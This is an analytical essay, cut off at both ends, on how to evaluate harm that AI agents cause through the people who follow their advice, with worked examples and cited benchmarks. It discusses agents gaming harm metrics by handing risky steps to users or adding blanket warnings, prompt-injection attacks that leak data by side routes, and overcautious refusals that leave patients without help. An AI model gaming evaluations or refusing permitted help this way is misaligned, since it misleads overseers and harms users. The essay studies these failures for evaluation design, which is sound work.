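| Mild | Rated 3 | Rated 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | Rated 2 | Rated 8 | 8 |
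| Severe | Rated 1 | Rated 9 | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Wu and colleagues call the two kinds of error commission and omission, but here the terms describe the AI's advice, not the doctor's decision.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wanted to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the automatic grader found no errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a slower infusion with protective drugs, which the paper presents as the weaker answer. Neither grade depends on what her doctor would have done after reading the advice.

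Twenty language models and four clinical AI tools made errors with the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, partly because the grader often marks an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it, although a doctor might well understand what was meant.

A language model graded the answers, but it only had to match each one to ratings physicians had already made. It agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78). Models may be less reliable without such ratings. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), a newer benchmark in which a panel of models scores answers for harm, cites a study where different models' absolute scores showed almost no agreement.

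### From potential harm to harm that follows

NOHARM's rates describe what could happen if a doctor applied the advice exactly as given. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events. Of the factors multiplied together earlier, the benchmark estimates how often advice is wrong and how severe the error is. It assumes a follow rate of 100 per cent and does not estimate the chance of damage.

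The weights don't measure damage either. The researchers chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable when they changed the weights slightly. Stability is a sensible reason to choose weights for ranking models, but it isn't evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and makes one severe error in each of 20. In 16 of those it omits a needed action, and in the other 4 it recommends a harmful one. Doctors working alone would omit the needed action in 10 of the 16 cases and take none of the 4 harmful actions. After reading the advice, they omit the needed action in 12 cases and take 3 of the harmful actions.

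- The benchmark counts 20 severe errors.
- The doctors' decisions contain 12 + 3 = 15.
- The excess error on these cases is 15 − 10 = 5.

If one in ten such errors injures a patient, the advice adds a net 0.5 injuries in these 20 cases. It may also prevent injuries in the other 80, where it contains no severe error.

Harm from AI advice depends on whether the doctor follows it, and it is especially hard to predict when the advice leaves something out. A missing recommendation matters only if the doctor would have thought of it without the AI or relied on the answer to be complete, and evaluators can't tell from the answer alone whether either is true.

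For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. This treats doing nothing as what Richens and colleagues call the default action. The comparison is fair for a patient who cannot get care, but most of these patients already had a doctor, so the relevant comparison for them is with what that doctor would have done without AI.

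The same paper includes an experiment that makes this comparison. Each of 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans against the same ratings, so they were scoring a person's decision, though no patient received the treatment. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have raised their scores above the model's.

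This is evidence about correct advice that physicians did not use. The paper compares the model's suggestions with the physicians' only for appropriate actions, so it does not report how often physicians followed wrong advice. The researchers could probably calculate that rate, because they have the conversations, the plans and a rating for each action.

### A ranking of conduct is not a rule for measurement

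One reason to concentrate on the agent's own actions is that causing harm directly seems morally worse than helping someone else cause it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, states that "direct harms are generally considered worse than facilitated harms", which occur through a third party's free actions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who later breaks into one, and a financial adviser who moves clients' money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does it on their instructions.

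Neither comparison covers an adviser who recommends a bad investment to a client who trusts the advice and buys it. Unlike the burglar, who knew he was breaking in, the client did not know the advice was wrong. The client is also the victim rather than a third party, so it is unclear how far the ranking applies to people who act on wrong advice in good faith.

Even where this ranking does apply, it ranks conduct, which helps to decide what an agent should do and how much blame it deserves. Measuring harm means establishing how much occurred, so a city's count of burglaries would include the one by the locksmith's student. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it would have happened anyway. For advice, nobody can estimate these well without knowing what users do.

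Suppose a company tests two agents for a month. Agent A causes 10 hours of outages directly and 60 through engineers who follow its advice. Agent B causes 30 hours directly and 10 through advice. A test of direct harm would favour A, although A caused 70 hours of outages in total and B only 40. The company might still decide that indirect harm deserves less weight, w:

A's weighted harm = 10 + 60w

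B's weighted harm = 30 + 10w

The two are equal when w = 0.4, so A is the better choice only if an hour of indirect harm counts for less than 0.4 hours of direct harm. The company can debate that weight only if someone has counted the 60 hours.

Counting only direct harm also rewards changes that don't reduce harm. A developer could improve an agent's score by making it give risky commands to the user instead of running them, even if users then ran every one. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, would be a good place to give totals for both direct harm and harm through users, so that readers could see whether a change reduced harm or only shifted it from the agent's actions to the users'.

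### Objections to counting what users do

Users often approve the commands that agents run, and any damage counts as direct harm even if the user approved carelessly. A critic might say that people who run a command themselves on an agent's advice are responsible for the harm because they could have refused. That argument is about blame, and it would also rule out counting the damage from approved commands, because carelessly approving a command is as free a choice as typing it in.

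The choice may also be less free than it looks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them almost no way to do so, and that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for checking. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own accounts, but the experiments on automation bias in medicine support its general point. Free choice does matter when people understand the risk. If an agent accurately describes a portfolio as risky and an investor buys it anyway, the advice was not wrong, and a loss should not be counted as a harm from that advice.

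Uncertain causation is a more serious problem. An outage may have several causes, and the engineer might have made the same mistake without the agent's advice. There may be no way to know for a single incident, but comparing many people with a no-advice arm solves much of the problem. If 60 of 200 people make harmful errors with the agent and 30 of 200 make them without it, the difference is 15 percentage points, give or take about 8, which is enough to show that the advice did harm.

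Tests of direct harm have uncertainties too. Three researchers checked a sample of the harms that the automatic evaluator reported in the computer-use study and confirmed 79.5 per cent of them. A comparison group that receives no advice helps little with very rare disasters, since even a large study may contain none. For those, evaluators have to grade how dangerous each piece of mistaken advice that someone followed was, instead of waiting for damage to occur.

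The last objection is that the result depends on the user as well as the agent, because wrong advice that misleads a novice may not fool an expert. This is true, but the result still depends on the user when an evaluation leaves out users' actions. In the computer-use study, small changes in the wording of a request led to harm in tasks that had previously caused none. Medical advice also varies with the user's input. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models a clinician's reasoning that included a harmful next step. One version of GPT-5 repeated 59.3 per cent of the mildly harmful steps and 25.9 per cent of those that could kill the patient.

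Evaluators can account for differences between users by testing each agent with the same mix of users and reporting results for each group. Suppose experts follow 10 per cent of an agent's wrong advice and novices follow 50 per cent. If both groups receive wrong advice equally often, users follow 18 per cent of it overall in a company where four in five are experts (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50), and 42 per cent where four in five are novices. A single published figure would be wrong for at least one of these companies, but each could work out its own from the two group rates.

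## Building an evaluation that counts what the user does

A test can count harm done by users only if its users can act. In a *dual-control environment*, both the agent and the user can change the state of a test world. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built one in *τ²-Bench* for customer support, where an agent often has to talk a customer through a repair it cannot make itself.

### How τ²-bench works

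In the benchmark's telecom tasks, a customer has a problem with their phone service. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can see the phone and change its settings. A language model called the *user simulator* plays the customer and has software tools to check the phone and change its settings. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to ask the customer to check the status bar and then switch the mode off.

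Barres and colleagues model this as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. It is decentralised because two players choose their own actions, and partially observable because neither player sees everything. The state of the test world has three parts:

state = (agent's database, user's database, history of messages and actions)

On each turn, one player sends a message or uses a tool. A transition function then determines the new state and what a player observes. A reward function scores the state from 0 to 1.

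The agent has 13 tools and the customer has 30. Half of the customer's tools change the phone, and the rest only read from it. Each fault comes with functions that create it (for example, by switching on airplane mode), repair it, and check the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection. Software combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The software also confirmed that the repairs solve each task and that the task stays unsolved if a repair is left out.

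The researchers also ran the tasks with no user and gave the agent all the tools, to find out how much harder it is to guide a user than to act alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 34 per cent of the tasks when it had to guide the user, 18 percentage points less than when it worked alone. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the drop was 25 points. Guiding a user may not explain the whole drop, because the agent working alone also received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success.

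These results are now out of date. According to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, the best models score about 99 per cent, so they have little trouble guiding this simulated customer. In March 2026, Barres announced an extended version, τ³-Bench, which also corrects some of the tasks.

However, the scores measure whether the agent solved the customer's problem, not whether anyone was harmed. If the final check looked only at the connection, an agent that restored it by telling the customer to erase the phone would get full marks. An agent that did no damage would still score zero if it never found the fault.

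*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring harm. It extended τ²-bench with states that must never occur, such as a refund issued without an identity check. Its 35 tasks include attacks on the agent, such as false information planted in a document. Across 14 models, agents failed in 26.9 per cent of runs without a user and 41.1 per cent of runs with one. But the benchmark scores whether the agent broke a security rule, and does not separately count harm done by a well-meaning user who followed the agent's advice.

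### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. Its parts come from existing benchmarks, but it is untested as a whole.

1. List the harmful states that could occur in the test world.
2. Give the user tools that can bring those states about.
3. Log every action, together with the advice that came before it.
4. Run the task again without the advice, or with correct advice, to find the excess harm.
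5. Weight each harm by its severity and by how far people can undo it.
6. Report direct and indirect harm side by side.

### Harmful states and the tools to reach them

Evaluators should write the list before they see any results, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence what they count as harm. They can use language models to generate candidate entries. For their medical benchmark, Wu and colleagues used eight models to generate good and bad actions for each case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. They merged similar suggestions, and physicians checked that each remaining one was plausible. Engineers could compile a list of harmful states for a company's systems in the same way.

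Each entry should describe an effect rather than a particular way of causing it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) examined a defence that removed an agent's email-sending tool. The benchmark's check looked for an email to the attacker and recorded no successful attacks, but in one run the agent had sent the attacker the information in a calendar invitation. A check for whether an outsider had received the information would have caught this.

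A check of the final state can also miss harm that ended before the test did. Someone who inspected the permissions at Meta after the exposure ended might have found nothing wrong. The test should check for harmful states after every action. The list should also include harms of inaction, such as a security certificate that expires because nobody renewed it, and the test has to run long enough for them to occur.

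The evaluator can confirm that the user's tools can cause harm by finding a sequence of tool calls that leads to each state on the list. There should also be a safe way to complete the task. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, checks for one to establish whether a refusal is justified.

Users also need ways to avoid the harm. Barres and colleagues let their simulated customer use tools only when the agent asked. This made the customer's behaviour more predictable but left it little room to reject bad advice. An engineer in a test of harm should be able to read the documentation, try a command on a test server, ask a colleague or refuse.

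Giving the simulated user tools seems to make it more reliable. Reviewers found simulator errors in 16 per cent of the telecom conversations, compared with 40 and 47 per cent in two older sets of tasks where the customer had no tools. But even 16 per cent is a high error rate when harms are rare. Evaluators would need to inspect every harmful run, because a simulator that misread correct advice could cause harm that was not the agent's fault.

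Each task should have one version in which the agent has the dangerous tools and another in which only the user has them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar design for money transfers, giving models the same instructions with and without working tools. Nobody could make a transfer in the version without tools, so the only outcome to judge was what the models wrote. If a user had held the tools in that version, the model's answer could still have led to a transfer.

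### Linking actions to advice

The log should record who acted, what they did, what they had seen beforehand and how the state changed. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that supports much of this. It labels every action with the role of whoever took it and separates what everyone can see from what only one party can see. People and agents can also act at any time instead of taking turns, which is closer to how engineers work. If an engineer runs a command before the agent has finished answering, evaluators can see from the log that the advice came too late to influence that command.

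A user who acts after receiving advice has not necessarily followed it. Owiredu-Ashley's software attributes an action to an attack only if details such as the recipient or the file match the attacker's goal. Evaluators can match actions to advice in the same way. If an agent recommends opening a folder to all staff and the engineer does so, the engineer has followed the advice. If the engineer opens it to only one team, they have followed part of the advice, and the log should record what the engineer changed.

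When an agent fails to give a warning, the log contains no advice to match. Evaluators must therefore decide in advance when a warning is due. AURA-Eval marks two points in each task that would suit this purpose: the step where the risk first appears and the moment just before the risky action. If the agent gives no warning between those points and the user goes ahead, the test records an omission error.

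Advice can also reach someone who never consulted the agent, as it did on Meta's forum, so each piece of advice should have an identifier that stays with it when someone forwards it. If engineers forward half of an agent's wrong answers to a colleague, and the colleagues act on 80 per cent of those, then colleagues act on 40 per cent of all the agent's wrong answers (0.5 × 0.8). A test that tracked only the first engineer would miss all of these cases.

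Harm caused by the colleague is still indirect harm, but it should have its own line in the results because the first engineer had a chance to stop it. The log should also include the wording the colleague saw, because the first engineer may have cut a warning or added a recommendation that made the answer more convincing.

### Running the task again

To find the excess harm, the evaluator restores the test world to the moment before the advice and lets the user continue without it. Deleting the advice from the log is not enough, because later events might have been different without it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) faced this problem in *Can You Undo It?*, where they applied a permission system to 2,158 recorded runs, about half of them from τ²-bench. They could count how often the system would have sent an approval request, but they could not determine what would have happened after a refusal.

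Only the advice should differ between the two versions. In DUMA-Bench, adding a user also made the interaction longer and gave the state more ways to change. Aleksandrov and colleagues therefore do not attribute the rise in failures to any one of these differences.

Each version also needs many runs, because a simulated user may behave differently each time. If users without advice cause the harm 10 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten runs will show no harm.

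As with Richens and colleagues' measure of harm, the result depends on the default action. One useful default is no advice, which shows whether users would be better off without the agent. Another is correct advice, which shows how much harm fixing the error would prevent.

The two comparisons can give very different results when an agent fails to warn. Suppose an engineer plans to delete an old backup to free disk space, and the agent helps without mentioning that it is the only complete copy. In 100 runs of each version, the engineer deletes the backup 60 times with the silent agent, 40 times with no agent and 10 times after a warning. The silent agent adds 20 deletions compared with no agent, perhaps because the engineer expected it to notice problems, while a warning would have prevented 50.

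The evaluator also has to decide how often simulated users follow wrong advice. Simulators may not behave like people, so setting the follow rate is safer than letting a language model determine it. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a simulated user. Fixed rules chose the user's replies with a set probability, and a language model chose the rest. Evaluators could adapt this method to test for harm, for example with a rule that makes the user follow wrong advice in half of the runs.

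If a task involves only one piece of wrong advice, the evaluator does not need to leave the user's decision to chance. In one set of runs the user always follows the advice, and in another the user always rejects it. The results then give the excess for any follow rate f:

excess harm = f × harm if followed + (1 − f) × harm if rejected − harm without advice

Harm after rejection needs its own term because a user who rejects wrong advice may make a different mistake.

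### Severity and reversibility

An evaluation should grade the severity of harms as well as count them, because the total can fall while severe harms become more common. One defence that Owiredu-Ashley examined reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 48 to 40 per cent of runs, but the number of runs in the two most severe categories rose from one to three. These numbers are too small to establish that the defence made severe harm more likely.

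Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from those with no effect to irreversible ones. Changes to access permissions are "hard to recover". Disclosing data is irreversible, even if someone later restores the permissions.

These classes do not say how much weight a harm should get. One way to set the weight is to add up three costs:

weight = damage before the repair + cost of the repair + damage that remains

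This is safer than multiplying a severity score by a penalty for irreversibility, because the severity score may already include lasting damage.

Repairs can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested restoring a file to the version before an agent's edit. In all eight tests where a colleague had worked on the file after that edit, restoring the file erased the colleague's work. An evaluation should count losses like this against the repair.

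People will disagree about the weights. One of the two authors reviewed the classes with the help of AI suggestions, and his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), people chose the better of two plans for recovering from harm that an agent had done. When two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa of 0.15). Evaluators should therefore publish the unweighted counts too. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask before acting, treats its weighting for irreversibility as a secondary measure.

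The same advice can also be more dangerous for some users than for others. Taking on a large debt, for example, is riskier for someone with no income. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood and severity of harm to a particular user on separate scales from 1 to 7. Evaluators should not multiply such a likelihood rating by a follow rate, because the rating may already include the chance that the user ignores the advice.

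### Reporting a range

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 20 of 500 tasks. A usual test counts 20 harms if the agent acts itself but none if it only advises, although users may carry out some of the errors. How often users followed advice varied widely in the medical studies, so an evaluator might calculate the harm at follow rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For simplicity, suppose that wrong advice always causes harm if users follow it and never if they reject it. Suppose also that without the agent, users would cause harm in 3 of the 20 tasks.

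| | Agent acts | Agent advises, follow rate 0.2 | Agent advises, follow rate 0.5 | Agent advises, follow rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harms | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected indirect harms | 0 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Excess over users alone | 17 | 1 | 7 | 13 |

The evaluator could report that the advising agent caused no direct harm but gave harmful advice in 20 of 500 tasks, which would lead to 4 to 16 indirect harms at follow rates from 0.2 to 0.8. A company that has measured its own follow rate can multiply it by 20 to estimate the number of indirect harms among its users.

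This range shows the result under different assumptions. It is not a confidence interval, and the middle figure of 10 is no more likely than the others. The error rate is also statistically uncertain, because another 500 tasks might contain more or fewer errors. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2.6 to 6.1 per cent, or 13 to 30 errors in 500 tasks. Combining the lowest error rate with the lowest follow rate gives about 3 harms, and combining the highest rates gives about 24.

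The follow rate can also determine which of two agents is safer. Suppose a second agent carries out the same tasks itself and causes harm in 8 of them. The advising agent causes less harm only if users follow fewer than 8 of its 20 wrong answers, which is a follow rate below 0.4. If the company's engineers follow wrong advice about half the time, the company should prefer the agent that acts, even though the advising agent would score better on a test of direct harm.

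The evaluator should run the no-advice version of all 500 tasks, not just the 20 with errors. The agent's correct advice on the other 480 may prevent harm that users would otherwise have caused.

### An access-control case, from log to score

Suppose an engineer has to give a company's analytics team access to a folder of sales reports. The parent folder also contains customer records, which only the support team should see. The agent wrongly recommends opening the parent folder to all staff. The evaluator's list of harmful states includes exposure, meaning staff outside the support team can open the records, and disclosure, meaning one of them has.

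| Entry | Event | Follows from | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent recommends opening the parent folder to all staff | – | Protected |
| 2 | Engineer opens the parent folder to all staff, without checking the documentation | Entry 1 | Exposed |
| 3 | Salesperson opens a customer record | Entry 2 | Exposed and disclosed |
| 4 | Engineer restores the old permissions two hours later | – | Disclosed |

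A check of the permissions after entry 4 would show nothing wrong, but checks after each action detect both harmful states. The folder and the group in entry 2 match the recommendation, so the engineer followed it in full. Following it was a commission error, and the harm is indirect because the engineer made the change.

The evaluator then restores the state before entry 1 and runs the task 100 times in each of three versions. Engineers who follow the recommendation expose the records every time. Engineers who reject it do so in 10 runs, as do those who never receive it, because they make the same mistake on their own. At a follow rate of 0.5, the excess is:

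0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.45 harms

The company assigns 2 points to the two hours of exposure, 3 to the repair (including finding out who opened what), and 15 to the disclosure, which nobody can undo. The total is 20 points. If someone opens a record whenever the records are exposed, the expected excess is 0.45 × 20 = 9 points. It falls to 3.6 points at a follow rate of 0.2 and rises to 14.4 points at a follow rate of 0.8.

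| | Agent advises | Agent makes the change itself |
|---|---|---|
| Excess direct harm | 0 | 18 points |
| Excess indirect harm | 9 points (3.6 to 14.4) | 0 |

If nobody had opened a record, the weight would fall from 20 to 5 points, and the expected excess at a follow rate of 0.5 would fall from 9 to 2.25. Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level severity scale would put the engineer's change at the second-highest level in either case, because the change gave other people access.

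### How the results can mislead

A developer could improve some of these figures without making an agent much safer. The table gives invented results for four versions of an agent on the same 500 tasks, with a follow rate of 0.5 on wrong advice.

| | Original | Hands risky steps to the user | Hands them over with a standard warning | Hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 450 | 440 | 440 | 200 |
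| Direct harms | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Indirect harms from wrong advice | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Harms after no usable advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| All harms | 22 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 |

Handing risky steps to the user cuts the agent's direct harm by 75 per cent. But the agent makes the same 20 errors as before and leaves 15 of them for users to carry out. Total harm falls by only a third, and only because users reject half of the wrong advice. If users followed all of it, there would still be 22 harms. Evaluators can recognise this shift when direct harm falls and indirect harm rises on the same tasks.

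Handing a risky step to the user can still be the right choice if users reject much more wrong advice than right advice, but someone has to measure what they do with the advice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that an agent could pay people to do things its own software cannot, and that nobody might be monitoring this.

The version that hedges everything tells users to consult a specialist about almost any question. It causes no direct harm and little harm through wrong advice, but it completes fewer than half of the tasks, and users who get no usable advice cause 15 harms on their own. Comparing this agent with correct advice would show how many of these harms a useful answer could have prevented. Comparing it with no agent would not reveal the problem, because an empty answer leaves users in much the same position as having no agent.

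*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found that graders can overlook this kind of harm. The benchmark scores harmful statements and harmful omissions separately, in 60 medical scenarios where safety training might discourage a good answer. In one, a patient had a ten-day supply of the sedative alprazolam, which is dangerous to stop suddenly, and could not find a doctor to prescribe more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one when the question seemed to come from a psychiatrist.

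Across the scenarios, a detailed evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but a simpler automatic grader gave 86.6 per cent of these a score of zero for omission. It is not obvious which was right. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the detailed evaluation, and the responses it graded included its own. Two physicians who used the simpler grader's rubric agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other. A test that records what users do after such a response would depend less on graders' opinions.

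A test should not penalize justified caution. *AgentBoundary* (2026) counts a refusal as needless only if a safe action was available and there is evidence that the agent misjudged what was safe or allowed. The second condition keeps ordinary failures to complete a task from counting as excessive caution.

The version with a standard warning tells users to check every answer with their security team. A grader who read only the answers might give it credit, but it causes exactly as much harm as the version without the warning. Evaluators should be suspicious of a warning that appears on nearly every answer, right or wrong, and leaves the follow rate unchanged. At Meta, the employee knew from a footer that the advice came from a bot and followed it anyway.

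An evaluation needs real participants to find out whether a warning helps people tell wrong advice from right. An evaluator who sets how often simulated users follow advice has already decided whether the warning works. Asking users to confirm each step, like warning them, may not help them spot wrong advice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with agents, found that final approval alone does not give users meaningful responsibility. Users may decide they don't need to look further because the code seems plausible and passes its checks.

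Double counting makes an agent look more dangerous than it is. In the access-control case, an evaluator might count the engineer's change, the exposure and the disclosure as three harms, although they belong to one incident with a weight of 20. If three colleagues received the same wrong advice and only one acted on it, there would still be only one harm. Evaluators can detect double counting by comparing the number of harms counted with the number of separate incidents in the test world.

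Each incident should therefore appear only once, in a column for direct, indirect or joint harm. Joint harm requires both an action by the agent and an action that a person takes on its advice. Suppose an agent switches off a company's backups and later wrongly tells an engineer that it is safe to delete a database. If the engineer deletes it, the loss is joint harm, because the company would still have the data if only one of those actions had happened.

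## Simulated users or real participants

In the access-control case, the expected harm ranged from 3.6 to 14.4 points, depending on how often engineers followed the wrong recommendation. An evaluator can narrow that range only by finding out what users do. The simplest substitute for a user is a simulator that follows all advice. A more realistic one follows wrong advice at a rate measured in people. The most expensive option is to recruit people for the test itself.

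| User | What it can estimate | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that follows all advice | Harm from wrong advice if nobody catches any errors | Errors people catch and right advice they reject | Computing time |
| Simulator tuned to measured follow rates | Expected harm among users like those in the original study | Changes in behaviour since that study | Computing time and an earlier study with people |
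| Recruited people | Follow rates on right and wrong advice, and the effect of a warning or a new interface | Very rare harms and behaviour when the stakes are real | Pay, recruitment, ethics review and several weeks |

A simulated user that follows all the advice it gets is a useful first check. If the harm would be tolerable even when nobody caught an error, the evaluator may not need to know how often real users follow the advice. But that conclusion is safe only if real users would get the same advice as the simulated one, and they may not.

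### The Oxford study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether language models help people make medical decisions at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual sources of information. Participants chose a response and named the medical conditions they had considered.

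The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge and had to consult one of the same three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

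The simulation made the models look much more helpful than they were. People who used a model chose the right response no more often than the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The simulated patients' accuracy was also a poor predictor of which scenarios people would find difficult. When the simulated patients' accuracy in choosing a response was 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people's accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher on average. Their accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to people's. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or none did.

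Part of the problem was that people left out necessary information. This happened in the first message in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

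Users can affect how often advice is wrong as well as how often someone follows it. Suppose a simulator that describes every problem fully gets 20 wrong answers in 500 tasks and follows them all, causing 20 harms. If real users ask vaguer questions and get 40 wrong answers in the same tasks, they will cause 24 harms even if they follow only 60 per cent of those answers. A simulator that follows all advice can therefore underestimate harm, even though it looks like the worst case.

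The models in this study date from 2024, and the researchers simulated patients with only one model and one prompt. Newer simulators might do better, but tests of customer-service agents, published in 2026, suggest that the problem persists.

### Simulated and human customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 451 people. These people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

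Most of the simulators were easier customers than people were. They gave more information at the start, were more polite and complained less. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29 per cent of people's messages but 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. In one task where the agent opened the wrong flight booking, the human customer bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while the simulated customer apologised and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to it. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often either kind of customer followed wrong advice, but simulators this cooperative would probably follow it more often than people would.

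Prompting the simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. This reduced its excessive politeness, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Training may work better than prompting. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that trained simulators' ratings of an assistant were closer to people's ratings than prompted simulators' ratings were. But a simulator that predicts whether users like an answer may not predict whether they will act on it.

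An average can also hide large errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed four tasks each. The agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of tasks with US participants and 50 per cent with simulated users, a difference of about 5 points. At individual levels of difficulty, however, the results differed by 15.1 points on average. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people.

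Some of that last gap may be due to chance. The researchers sorted the tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs, and an agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will fail all five runs about 17 per cent of the time. But chance is a less likely explanation for the tasks where the agent succeeded in three of the five runs, because its success rate with people on those tasks was only 39 per cent.

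The simulations also understated users' share of the blame for failed conversations. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those with simulators. Indirect harm depends on what users do, so an evaluation that relies on simulators may miss many of the mistakes it is meant to find.

The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for the second group. The rate at which one group follows AI advice may therefore not hold for another.

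Both studies tested only one agent with human participants, so they cannot show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) treats realistic behaviour and agreement on the ranking of agents as separate criteria. A simulator could be far too polite and still identify the better agent, if its politeness helped every agent equally.

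### Can simulators predict reliance?

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, came closer to testing whether a simulator can predict a follow rate. They used an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answers covered five subjects and expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. These are some of the reliance rates for people and for two of the models:

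| Subject and certainty of the answer | People | Qwen 72B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 1.8% | 33.4% |
| College mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty, Mistral Small's rates were wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Predicting people's overall average for every combination would have been wrong by 27.2 points, so the model was only slightly better than a fixed guess. If an agent made 20 harmful errors and people followed 60 per cent of them, 12 harms would result. With a follow rate that was wrong by 22.5 points, the estimate would be 7.5 or 16.5 harms.

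Both models put the 15 rates in roughly the right order, but mainly because they relied less on answers that sounded unsure. They predicted the smaller differences between subjects poorly. Wang and Hu conclude that their test does not justify using such models even to choose which conditions to study with people. Wang and Hu tested only open models, so the strongest current models might do better. Rel-A.I. also measured reliance on answers in general, not specifically on wrong ones.

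Studies with people show that the rate at which they follow AI advice in one setting may not hold in another. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model persuaded participants 61 per cent of the time when they were unsure of their first answer, but only 21 per cent of the time when they were very confident and had received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. A simulator tuned to the first figure would predict almost three times the actual harm in the second situation.

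### Users can mislead the agent

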